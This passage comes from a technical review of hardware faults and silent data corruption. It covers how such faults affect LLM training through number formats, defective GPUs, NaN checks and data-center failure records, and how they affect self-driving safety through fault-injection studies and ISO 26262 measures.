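Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by BF16 and then FP16. They base this on the spread of final perplexity, which was narrowest in FP8. Crashed runs have no final perplexity, so the ranking doesn't reflect FP8's main weakness, which is that its runs crashed most often.

For example, if the smaller model were trained 1,000 times in each format, 581 runs would finish in FP8, and 576 of them (99%) would have normal perplexity. In FP16, 833 would finish, and 723 of them (87%) would have normal perplexity. FP8 would have the higher share of normal models among finished runs, but FP16 would produce 147 more of them. BF16 falls between the two on both measures.

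The choice between FP8 and FP16 depends on how much worse a silently damaged model is than a crash. Engineers notice a crash and can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, but they may release a damaged model without knowing. Per 1,000 runs, FP8 has 252 more crashes than FP16 and 105 fewer finished models with changed perplexity. On these figures, FP8 is the better choice if an undetected change is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a crash. The ratio would be different with another mix of error rates, and some of the changed models were only slightly worse.

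The explanation for the ranking is weaker than the measurements. The researchers suggest that FP16's wide range lets corrupted numbers become large without becoming infinite, so training continues with bad values, but the layout of the formats does not support this.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
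| FP8, more precise version | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8, wider version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |

BF16 has by far the widest range. Flipping its top exponent bit can change a number by a factor of 2¹²⁸, compared with 2¹⁶ in FP16. BF16 therefore does not limit the worst effect of a single flipped bit, as the paper argues.

Real defects complicate the comparison further because a chip may use different circuits for different formats. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four of ByteDance's defective GPUs. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16. Three gave wrong results in FP32, the 32-bit format that training software often uses for sensitive calculations. Two failed in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. The test did not include FP8, and four GPUs are too few to rank the formats in general, but on these GPUs changing the format could activate a defect or avoid it.

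### Training on real defective machines

Silent errors have disrupted very large jobs, including the training of Llama 3 and Gemini. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faults, because simulated ones may not be realistic. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines, each with several accelerators, that had failed its tests for silent errors. Some of the machines were healthy at first and began to fail after use in training.

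The researchers paired each defective machine with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation, so all healthy machines gave identical results and any difference had to come from the hardware.

The researchers measured the errors at three levels of detail, using models similar to Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. To study single calculations, they replaced the defective machine's results with the correct ones from a healthy machine after each block of a layer, so that errors didn't build up. To study the gradients of a whole training step, they corrected only the weights, at the end of each step. Finally, they let both machines train without correction.

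On Node 11, 2.9% of the values in one part of the forward pass were wrong, while three machines had no errors in this test. On Node 9, the worst average relative error in a block was about ten trillion. But the combined error in a step's gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their correct size.

Over 2,500 steps of training from scratch, the loss on every defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. On Node 13 the drift began only after step 450. Once the drift began, its speed was similar on most machines, although their error rates differed greatly. The researchers conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the two runs separate. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of harm, both in these runs and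 in the simulated runs with gradual drift.

The most serious failure occurred during fine-tuning, in which a trained model is trained further for a specific task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of questions. The table compares the results from four of the defective machines on CosmosQA, a reading test, with the same machines' error rates in the earlier experiments.

| Machine | Wrong values in forward attention | Largest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
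|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.79% |
| Node 6 | About 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0.00% |
| Node 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| Node 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.61% |
| Node 12 | None detected | 0.2% | 90.79% |

(Attention is the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens.)

Node 6 made very few errors in the earlier test, but the loss of the model trained on it jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model had no time to recover. Loss also spiked on other machines, but earlier, and those models recovered. The Node 6 model's accuracy of zero is well below random guessing on multiple-choice questions, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. It also scored zero on RACE, another reading test, but performed normally on the other four tasks.

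Most of the other fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy machine, even when their answers to individual questions differed. For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained another model on a healthy machine with the data in a different order. On CosmosQA, its answers differed from the original model's in 6.7% of cases, more than for any defective machine except Node 6. ScienceQA was an exception, because the model trained on Node 9 differed in 21.5% of cases and the one trained on reordered data in 14.6%.

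The sample is small, with fifteen machines from one provider. All had failed the provider's tests, so the sample excludes defects that those tests can't activate. The measurements may also have reduced the errors. Node 14 seldom made an error when the researchers corrected every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they corrected only the weights. The researchers attribute the difference to the frequent corrections, which left the accelerators less busy.

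To find conditions that make the damage worse, three members of the group trained models on 12 defective machines with different settings (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*). At a learning rate of 0.0005, the final loss was at most 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. At 0.005, training collapsed on one machine, and the paper counts five machines as significantly worse. The healthy machine reached its lowest loss at this higher rate, so the best setting for healthy hardware can be risky on faulty hardware.

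When Pei and colleagues instead started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the sensitive early phase, the same high learning rate raised the loss by at most 0.05%. This agrees with the simulated result that early faults do more damage.

Model size could also determine whether a defect had any effect. One machine trained the standard model without errors and a wider one with almost normal results, but produced NaNs with the widest. This may be because larger models keep the chip busier or produce more extreme numbers. A machine could therefore pass a short test with a small model but fail in a large job.

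### Errors that fade and errors that last

An error that immediately raises the loss a lot can do less lasting harm than one that hardly changes it at first. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest loss after a fault with the loss at the end of training. They corrupted 100,000 values in one chosen part of a layer, at 1% of training steps, in two models with 124 million and 135 million weights.

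In attention, the model calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to determine how much each token should draw on the others, then combines the values accordingly. In the experiments, errors in the values, or in the feed-forward block that follows attention, caused large jumps in the loss. These jumps faded as later layers rescaled the numbers and training continued with correct updates. Errors in queries and keys caused only small jumps but left the largest differences at the end of training. They change which tokens the model draws on without producing unusually large numbers that would be easy to spot.

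In the backward pass, the affected part of the layer mattered less than the size of the gradients. A BF16 gradient of 0.001 has the exponent bits 01110101. If the bit worth 8 flips from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes 256 times larger, or 0.256. If the bit worth 16 flips from 1 to 0, the gradient becomes 65,536 times smaller and has almost no effect. Small gradients have more zeros in the high exponent bits, so flips are more likely to enlarge them.

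Xia and colleagues studied transient faults, but the same arithmetic applies to a stuck bit. If the exponent bit worth 8 is stuck at 1, every gradient of 0.001 that passes through it becomes 0.256. Their results for queries and values are harder to apply here, because a permanent defect in a multiplier can affect queries, keys, values and gradients in turn. It could therefore cause both brief jumps and lasting damage in the same run.

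Whether training can recover also depends on how often an error returns. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) simulated intermittent faults by flipping bits at the inputs of a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions. Without faults, a model with 60 million weights reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. With one particularly harmful fault, the results were as follows:

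| How often the fault occurred | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

A loss of 7.38 corresponds to a perplexity about 22 times as high as normal. When errors occurred at one step in 1,000, the model had time to recover between them, which fits Tyagi and colleagues' results at low error rates.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass seldom affected the final loss, but in the GPT-2 experiments such errors were among the most harmful. This may be largely because Altenbernd and colleagues changed one bit position in one small part of the GPU, whereas the H100 signatures in the GPT-2 experiments could damage whole patches or rows of values.

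### What NaN checks catch and miss

A NaN anywhere in the forward pass usually spreads to the loss, so software can check for NaNs by examining only one number per step. Tyagi and colleagues ran their experiments with and without this check. In FP16, many runs that would have crashed without the check spiked and recovered instead. In BF16, the check reduced crashes and the damage to models that finished training.

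The check can't detect wrong values that are still valid numbers. Some FP16 runs finished with perplexity up to about 600% above normal, and the check made such results less common but did not eliminate them. It also doesn't detect gradual drift at all. Checking the size of the loss doesn't help much either. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a tenth of the values in a training job by 1% or 10%, the loss differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

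Xia and colleagues tested a check for NaNs and infinities on two larger models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. When each fault corrupted 10 values, perplexity ended about 4 to 5 points above normal with or without the check. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, training failed without the check, while both models finished training with it but had perplexities 29 and 37 points above normal.

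Skipping steps with NaNs can also fail when the problem starts before the first NaN. Pei and colleagues tried it when they repeated the training on the real machine that had produced NaNs with the widest model, and training still broke down after about 1,500 steps. The gradients had already been growing abnormally large, and skipping a step did not correct the earlier updates.

Gradient clipping can even hide a failure. To scale the gradients down, the software multiplies each one by

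limit / norm,

where the norm is their combined size. Altenbernd and colleagues found that a fault can make the norm infinite. The multiplier is then zero, and so are all the clipped gradients. The optimizer learns nothing from that step and continues in the direction of its earlier updates. The loss may still be an ordinary number, so a check on the loss alone would pass. The researchers used a single GPU, but they point out that in a job that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could waste the work of all the others for that step.

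## Failure records from data centers

Companies that train large models have good reason to record hardware failures, because one faulty chip can stall thousands of others. Most large training jobs are synchronous, so every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next. If one GPU fails, the whole job goes back to its last checkpoint. Operators therefore usually count interruptions from all causes.

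### The Llama 3 and Gemini counts

The best-known record is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, the cluster had 16,384 GPUs, and the GPUs or their memory caused about half of the unexpected interruptions.

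Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent data corruption. That is 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, or 1.8% of the roughly 327 with a hardware cause. Google estimated that Gemini's training had one such event every week or two, which would be four to eight in 54 days. Meta's count falls within that range, but the agreement may be partly coincidence, because the companies used different chips and each could count only the events it noticed.

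Neither count separates permanent faults from transient ones. Six interruptions could come from six chips or from one chip that failed six times. Both counts are also more than two years old.

### How rare failures add up

An interruption every three hours does not mean that the individual chips are unreliable. Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the server and network, causes one interruption every *M* hours on average. If any failure stops the job, a job with *N* GPUs has

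time between interruptions = *M* / *N*.

The Llama 3 job used about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours). With 419 unexpected interruptions, *M* was about 51,000 hours, or 5.8 years. At that rate, a server with eight such GPUs would run for an average of almost nine months between interruptions, while the full job ran for an average of 3.1 hours. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the job had about a 0.04% chance of running for a whole day without an unexpected interruption.

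In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) call a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" at more than 10,000 GPUs. If the rate is per day, 10,000 GPUs would average one failure a day, though about 37% of days would have none. The Llama 3 rate was nearly five times as high, at 0.047% per GPU per day.

The same formula can be used to compare jobs of different sizes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware failures almost every week during training on 480 GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours for the mean time to failure of a job with 1,024 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in another Meta job, and estimate a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) give the most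 recent figure in *Inside Prometheus*, which describes Meta's newest training cluster.

| Training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 (hardware failures only) | 480 | About a week | About 81,000 |
| Meta job cited in 2024 | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | About 8,100 |
| Llama 3 (unexpected only) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | About 51,000 |
| Meta job reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | About 83,000 |
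| Meta estimate from 2026 | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | Not given | Not given | About 47,000 |

(The row for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server, as is usual for the H100.)

The last column varies tenfold, partly because operators define interruptions differently, so it can't be used to rank the chips. Still, newer clusters in the table are not clearly more reliable per GPU than the one that trained Llama 3. The formula may also be too optimistic for the largest jobs. At the failure rate of the job with 32,000 GPUs, a job with 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes, but the figure for a job of that size is every 18 minutes. One possible reason is that a cluster of that size has to span several buildings, which requires extra network equipment.

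### Causes of interruptions

Salpekar and colleagues also break down the 678 interruptions in the job with 32,000 GPUs. They do not state the period these interruptions cover, but the reported rate implies about 74 days.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
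| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Everything else, including software bugs and maintenance | 253 | 37.3% |

Most of these categories name the failed part or the symptom, and either kind of fault could be the cause. A communication timeout means only that some GPU did not respond in time, perhaps because of a defective chip, a bad cable or a software bug. The smaller categories include system hangs that usually went away after a reboot, which suggests that permanent faults did not cause them.

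Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions from silent errors to seven servers, about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 in the job. Random radiation would be very unlikely to hit the same few servers an average of five times each, so the causes were probably lasting defects.

In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Investigations like this took several hours to several days.

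*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) covers three months of failures in all language-model training on the company's platform, sorted by how easy they are to diagnose. Explicit failures come with an error message or exit code. Implicit failures are hangs, slowdowns and abnormal training results, often with no obvious cause. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the counts as 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, so about one in seven was implicit. It attributes them to a single job with 9,600 GPUs, but according to the ByteDance paper they come from every language-model training job on the platform. Without the total number of GPUs, the counts can't be turned into a failure rate per chip.

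A broken chip or a software bug can cause failures in either of ByteDance's categories, so neither category corresponds to permanent faults. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs causing an error that appeared only with certain number formats.

### Error logs from the Delta supercomputer

Error logs are more detailed than lists of interruptions but easier to misread. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days from January 2022 to May 2024. Nvidia's driver writes a numbered code to the system log when it detects a problem. The researchers merged identical messages logged within five seconds of each other. This left 63,253 errors on the 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, an average of one per 67 hours of operation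 for each server of four or eight GPUs.

Uncontained memory errors, which the GPU failed to isolate from other programs, made up 61% of the total. Another 30% were errors in the unit that manages memory addresses, although a bug in a user's program can also cause these. Faulty links between GPUs caused 5%, and 3% came from the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that sets up and manages the GPU.

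A single GPU produced 99% of the uncontained memory errors and about three-fifths of all the errors in the study. Without the worst GPUs for each type of error, the average time between errors rises from 67 to 190 server-hours. A long run of errors on one chip suggests a permanent fault but doesn't prove it. For example, one uncontained error lasted 17 days because no one was monitoring for it, and the standard remedy for such errors is a reset.

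Cui and colleagues did not separate permanent faults from transient ones, because operators have to deal with the error either way. They conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. But they left uncontained memory errors out of that comparison, and memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Meta's record counts interruptions, while Cui and colleagues counted logged errors, many of which never stop a job.

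The GSP results are more relevant to stalls. Over 99% of GSP errors recurred or left the GPU unusable, and all 36 user jobs that encountered a GSP error failed. One incident took a server out of use for 23 hours while its other jobs finished and it rebooted. These failures are consistent with the circuit simulations, in which some control faults stopped the whole chip, but firmware bugs and heavy workloads can also cause GSP errors.

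Delta's H100s were new and lightly used, so their failure record is limited. Of 112 events recorded from August 2024, 70 had a code that Nvidia's manual does not describe in detail. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers only memory errors, but in a much larger sample of 10,693 A100s on Delta and two other supercomputers, over 67.77 million GPU-hours.

### Lasting defects in Google's fleet

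Google's figures are the most useful for permanent faults because they count defective chips instead of interruptions. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that factory tests miss manufacturing defects in about 5,000 chips per million, while the industry expects 100 to 500. Some of these chips are faulty from the start, and others degrade early in use. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption, and the rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms.

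These estimates cover ordinary processors as well as accelerators, though Mitra and colleagues found high rates regardless of chip type. They confirmed that the defective chips produced errors repeatedly, which rules out one-off disturbances as the cause.

Proving that a chip is defective can take experts several months, and Google usually replaces the chip instead. Google sends fewer than 10% of the detected chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing the ones most worth studying. The makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of the returned chips. Another 29% failed tests they had passed when new, so their defects had probably developed in use.

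### Why silent errors go uncounted

Crashes and hangs more or less log themselves, because the job stops and someone has to restart it. Silent corruption enters the record only if someone looks for it. For one Google server platform, Mitra and colleagues list how the company found its defective machines:

- Tests before deployment found 12%.
- Later tests, on idle or partly idle machines, found 29%.
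- Analysis of suspicious events and other warning signs found 49%.
- Checks built into important software found 10%.

An operator that tested machines only before deployment would have found about one in eight of the defective machines, so its records would have greatly understated the number of defects. Mitra and colleagues call their count of chips with silent errors a lower bound because their tests are not thorough enough to find every affected chip.

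Silent errors are hard to find partly because a defective chip can work correctly for weeks. In Google's checks of training jobs, the median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 45 days. At that rate, an eight-hour test with the same workload would have less than a 1% chance of detecting an error. Stress tests should have a better chance because engineers design them to provoke faults.

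These figures also give a rough idea of how many silent errors the Llama 3 record could have missed. If 1,000 chips per million cause silent errors, a cluster of 16,384 would contain about 16 such chips. If each produced one wrong output every 45 days, together they would produce about 19 in 54 days. Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent corruption, which suggests that six is a minimum. The estimate is crude because Google's rates may not apply to Nvidia's GPUs, not all the defects would be present at once, and many wrong outputs would not interrupt training.

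Silent corruption's share of Meta's unexpected interruptions rose from 1.4% for Llama 3 to 5.5% in the later job. The later category also includes other numerical errors, and Meta had by then developed a tool to search for silent errors, which would lead it to report more of them. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that the chips got worse.

Regular health checks do not catch every fault. Meta's research clusters run them every five minutes, according to *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*. But Vashishtha (2026), an engineer who manages firmware updates, warns in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* that such checks catch "loud failures". Many other faults appear only after hours of work or when hundreds of chips communicate under full load. Ma and colleagues point out that cloud providers can run their tests only when no customer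 is using the machine. A chip that becomes defective during a training run of several months may therefore stay in use until the run ends.

Even a hang can be recorded late or under the wrong cause. Vashishtha describes an update that stopped automatically because too many machines had failed to reboot cleanly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours on a known hardware problem, which the update only exposed. Failure records can also miss slow chips. During the Llama 3 training, Meta found that some GPUs kept working but held up the others and were hard to detect.

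The responsible machine is much easier to find when a job visibly stops than when it produces silent errors. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool on about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them. Each analysis took less than five seconds, whereas engineers spent hours or days on silent errors.

### The cost of keeping a job running

Frequent interruptions waste computing time even when every repair succeeds. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous job with about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

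Operators can shorten the delay by keeping spare chips ready, but they have to pay for chips that do no work. K2's developers kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. Meta keeps a larger share in reserve at Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In October 2026, The Register reported that over 11% of them had failed or were idle. *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), a summary of that report, explains that the GPUs work in groups of 72, with 64 active and eight in reserve. Eight out of 72 is 11.1%, so planned spares account for nearly the whole figure.

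Without the spares, one failed GPU could stop training across a whole rack. A spare makes recovery much faster, though it does not prevent the interruption. At this ratio, the full cluster of about a million GPUs would have about 111,000 in reserve.

Meta also loses time on the active GPUs. Lee and colleagues report that goodput, the share of computing time that advances the training, was above 85% for the first stage of training Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model, and above 90% for the reinforcement learning that followed. If the 85% applies only to the active GPUs, about 76% of all installed GPU time advanced the training in the first stage (64/72 × 85%).

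The published interruption rates for Prometheus differ. ServerNews gives about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, down from about 1,000 when the cluster started. Lee and colleagues report an average of 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, which is about four a day for the same number of GPUs. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of interruption. Lee and colleagues add that firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

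Meta's target is one interruption per 100,000 GPU-hours, according to ServerNews. Even at that rate, a cluster of a million GPUs would have an interruption about every six minutes. Meta therefore trains several copies of the model in parallel, so that a failure stops one copy while the others continue.

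## Self-driving and medical diagnosis: tests, recalls and safety rules

A training job that loses a GPU can restart from its last checkpoint, but a self-driving car can't go back and redo a decision it made on the highway. If a fault makes a diagnostic system miss a disease, the patient may not have another scan for a year. The harm from a fault therefore depends on when it occurs and what the system misses because of it, and average accuracy measures neither.

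### A late answer at highway speed

A car keeps moving while its computer stalls:

distance traveled = speed × length of the stall.

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) gives the speed limit on US freeways as roughly 33.5 meters per second (about 75 miles per hour). At that speed, a car travels 33.5 meters during a one-second stall, and about 315 meters in the roughly 9.4 seconds that Buccellato and colleagues needed to reload the configuration of a faulty FPGA.

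Self-driving cars have little time to spare even during normal processing. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) cites an estimate that a self-driving car needs to classify each camera image within 33 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.1 meters.

An example shows how much a stall can matter. Suppose a car at 33.5 meters per second detects a stopped truck 100 meters ahead and can brake at 8 meters per second squared. Jha, Cui and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, cite a braking reaction time of 0.85 seconds for automated vehicles, slightly longer than the 0.82 seconds for people. The car covers 28.5 meters in that time and then needs

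33.5² / (2 × 8) ≈ 70.1 meters

to stop. It comes to rest 1.4 meters from the truck.

If the computer also stalls for one second, only 38 meters remain when the brakes come on, and the car hits the truck at

√(33.5² − 2 × 8 × 38) ≈ 22.7 meters per second,

or about 51 miles per hour. A network that kept answering on time but failed to recognize the truck for one second would cause the same crash. In this example, the car can tolerate a stall of only about 0.04 seconds, slightly more than the time for one camera image.

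Late outputs have caused emergencies on real roads, even without a known hardware fault. In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) collected over 200 hours and 2,000 miles of data from Pony.ai's self-driving test cars. Several times, a car had to brake hard because its software was late processing data from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. In one case, an SUV was crossing an intersection that the car was about to enter. The longest delays typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, so the average delay was a poor measure of safety.

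*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports how missing camera images affect driving, using results from ADDT, an earlier test platform in which real Nvidia Jetson boards drive a simulated car. The cameras deliver ten images a second, and the software treats an image that arrives too late as missing. The table shows the share of runs in which the car completed its maneuver.

| Maneuver | 1% of images missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
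|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp curve | 100.0% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Missing images affected overtaking most because the car has to track other vehicles closely over time. These figures probably understate the effect of a stall, because a one-second stall removes ten images in a row. If the missing images were spread at random, a 10% loss would remove about one image a second, and only 1% of pairs of consecutive images would both be missing.

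### One-off and longer-lasting errors

Faults that corrupt a single calculation rarely endanger a simulated car. In a 2019 study, Jha and colleagues tested DriveAV, Nvidia's self-driving software, in three freeway scenarios. In each of 2,400 runs, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. Of these faults, 1.9% changed the commands for steering, throttle or brakes, and 7.35% made the software crash (about three-fifths of these cases) or hang. The car never came within a meter of the obstacle ahead or left its lane.

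Self-driving software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a result based on new sensor data soon replaces a wrong one. The software also combines data from several sensors and smooths its commands. These defenses work less well against permanent faults.

The researchers then simulated longer-lasting errors by changing the output of one software module for 10 to 100 consecutive images, or about 1.3 to 13 seconds at 7.5 images a second. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 images, and the car compensated by braking. In a run with Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, the throttle was fully open for 30 images, and the error began too late for the car to stop safely. The outcome depended on how much room the car had when the error began.

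To find dangerous moments, the researchers calculated a safety margin for the car:

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is the distance that the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is the distance it needs to stop. They called a fault critical if δ was positive without the fault and would be zero or negative with it. In one example, another vehicle's lane change had already reduced the margin from 20 meters to 2. The researchers then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking could no longer prevent a crash.

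The researchers had 41 kinds of wrong output to test in 2,400 scenes, or 98,400 combinations for each scenario. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days per scenario, so the researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables affect each other, to predict which faults would be critical. This took less than four hours and selected 561 faults across three urban scenarios. When the researchers simulated these faults, 460 (82%) led to a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian.

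The 82% measures how well the search worked, not how dangerous a typical hardware fault is. The researchers chose which wrong value to introduce and when, and a real defect might never produce that value. All 460 hazards occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. A one-off error has to coincide with one of these scenes to do harm, while a permanent fault is already present when the car reaches one. A permanent fault may also become apparent earlier, when the car still has room to stop.

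Errors in stored weights affect every image until the software reloads the weights, so they fall between one-off and permanent faults. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues flipped two bits at a time in the neural network of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system. They flipped two because standard error-correcting codes can repair only one. In some tests, they searched for the bits that would most change the car's predicted path and flipped them when the car was close to another vehicle or the edge of its lane.

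| Bits and timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% |
| Random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% |
| Selected bits, dangerous moment | 42% | 76% |

Random bit flips were hardly more dangerous than no fault, but selected flips at dangerous moments ended in an accident in 85.5% of runs. The network has more than 53 billion pairs of bits, so a random memory defect is unlikely to hit one of the most harmful pairs. But if a permanent defect does hit one, it will probably still corrupt the weights at the next dangerous moment.

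When Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in different stages of the driving software, errors in control did the most harm, followed by errors in planning and then perception. Control errors act directly on the steering and brakes, whereas later stages can filter out some perception errors. Cars use neural network accelerators largely for perception, so planning and control may limit the harm from some wrong outputs, but they can't correct for data that never arrive because an accelerator has stalled.

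### Permanent faults in a simulated car

Jha, Cui and colleagues ran the most direct test of permanent faults. They developed DiverseAV, a method that runs two copies of the driving software on the same hardware and alternates camera images between them. Consecutive images look similar but differ in many bits, so a hardware fault is likely to affect the two copies differently. To test whether the method detects dangerous faults, they first measured how often faults were dangerous.

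The driving software used a neural network that turns images from three front cameras into a path for the car. Each run put the car in one of three risky situations: the vehicle ahead brakes hard, another vehicle cuts in, or two vehicles collide in front of it. The researchers imitated a permanent fault by corrupting the result of one type of processor instruction, such as an addition, every time the software used it. They tested 171 types on the GPU and 131 on the CPU, three times in each situation. For comparison, they injected transient faults, each of which corrupted a single result.

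| Fault | Runs with an active fault | Hang or crash | Accident | More than 2 m off course, no accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, GPU | 1,539 | 16.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Transient, GPU | 1,500 | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Permanent, CPU | 1,179 | 72.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Transient, CPU | 1,068 | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

Permanent GPU faults caused hangs and crashes about twice as often as transient ones, and accidents about eight times as often. The accident ratio is uncertain because it is based on 17 accidents from permanent faults and two from transient ones. Fourteen of the 17 happened when another vehicle cut in, and none happened in the scenario with the collision ahead.

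The CPU mostly loaded and set up the program, while the GPU ran the network. A wrong CPU result therefore usually stopped the program before it could steer the car wrongly, as faulty integer arithmetic on a GPU usually does.

The percentages don't directly predict how often a defective chip would cause an accident. The test gave each type of instruction equal weight, although a defect is more likely to hit a large circuit than a small one. It also corrupted every use of an instruction, but a defect in one of a GPU's many arithmetic units would affect only the work that runs there. The three repeats used the same type of instruction, so the 17 accidents could have come from as few as five of the 171 types.

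A bigger limitation is that the researchers treated hangs and crashes as safe, assuming that the car would detect them and switch to a backup system that could, for example, park it. The 2019 study made a similar assumption. Neither study tested whether the backup would take over quickly enough.

Permanent GPU faults caused 247 hangs and crashes, and 17 accidents through wrong outputs. If the backup failed to prevent an accident in 7% of the hangs and crashes (17 / 247), they would cause as many accidents as the wrong outputs did. In the truck example, a backup that needed a full second to take over would be too late.

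### The measures in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It classifies safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. For hardware, the standard uses a failure rate, two measures of how well the system covers its faults, and a time limit.

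Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. According to the DiverseAV paper, the main chip of a self-driving car must have a rate below 10 FIT at the strictest safety level, counting only residual failures, the dangerous ones that remain despite the protections. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* gives the same limit as fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical functions. At 10 FIT, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would together have between three and four such failures a year.

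A chip may crash far more often than the 10 FIT limit if the car detects each crash and reaches a safe state in time. The GPUs that trained Llama 3 had about one interruption from all causes per 51,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 20,000 FIT. That is 2,000 times the limit, but interruptions that a car handled safely would not count toward it.

The first coverage measure concerns faults that could cause harm on their own. In simplified form, it is

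single-fault coverage = 1 − (rate of uncovered dangerous faults / total fault rate).

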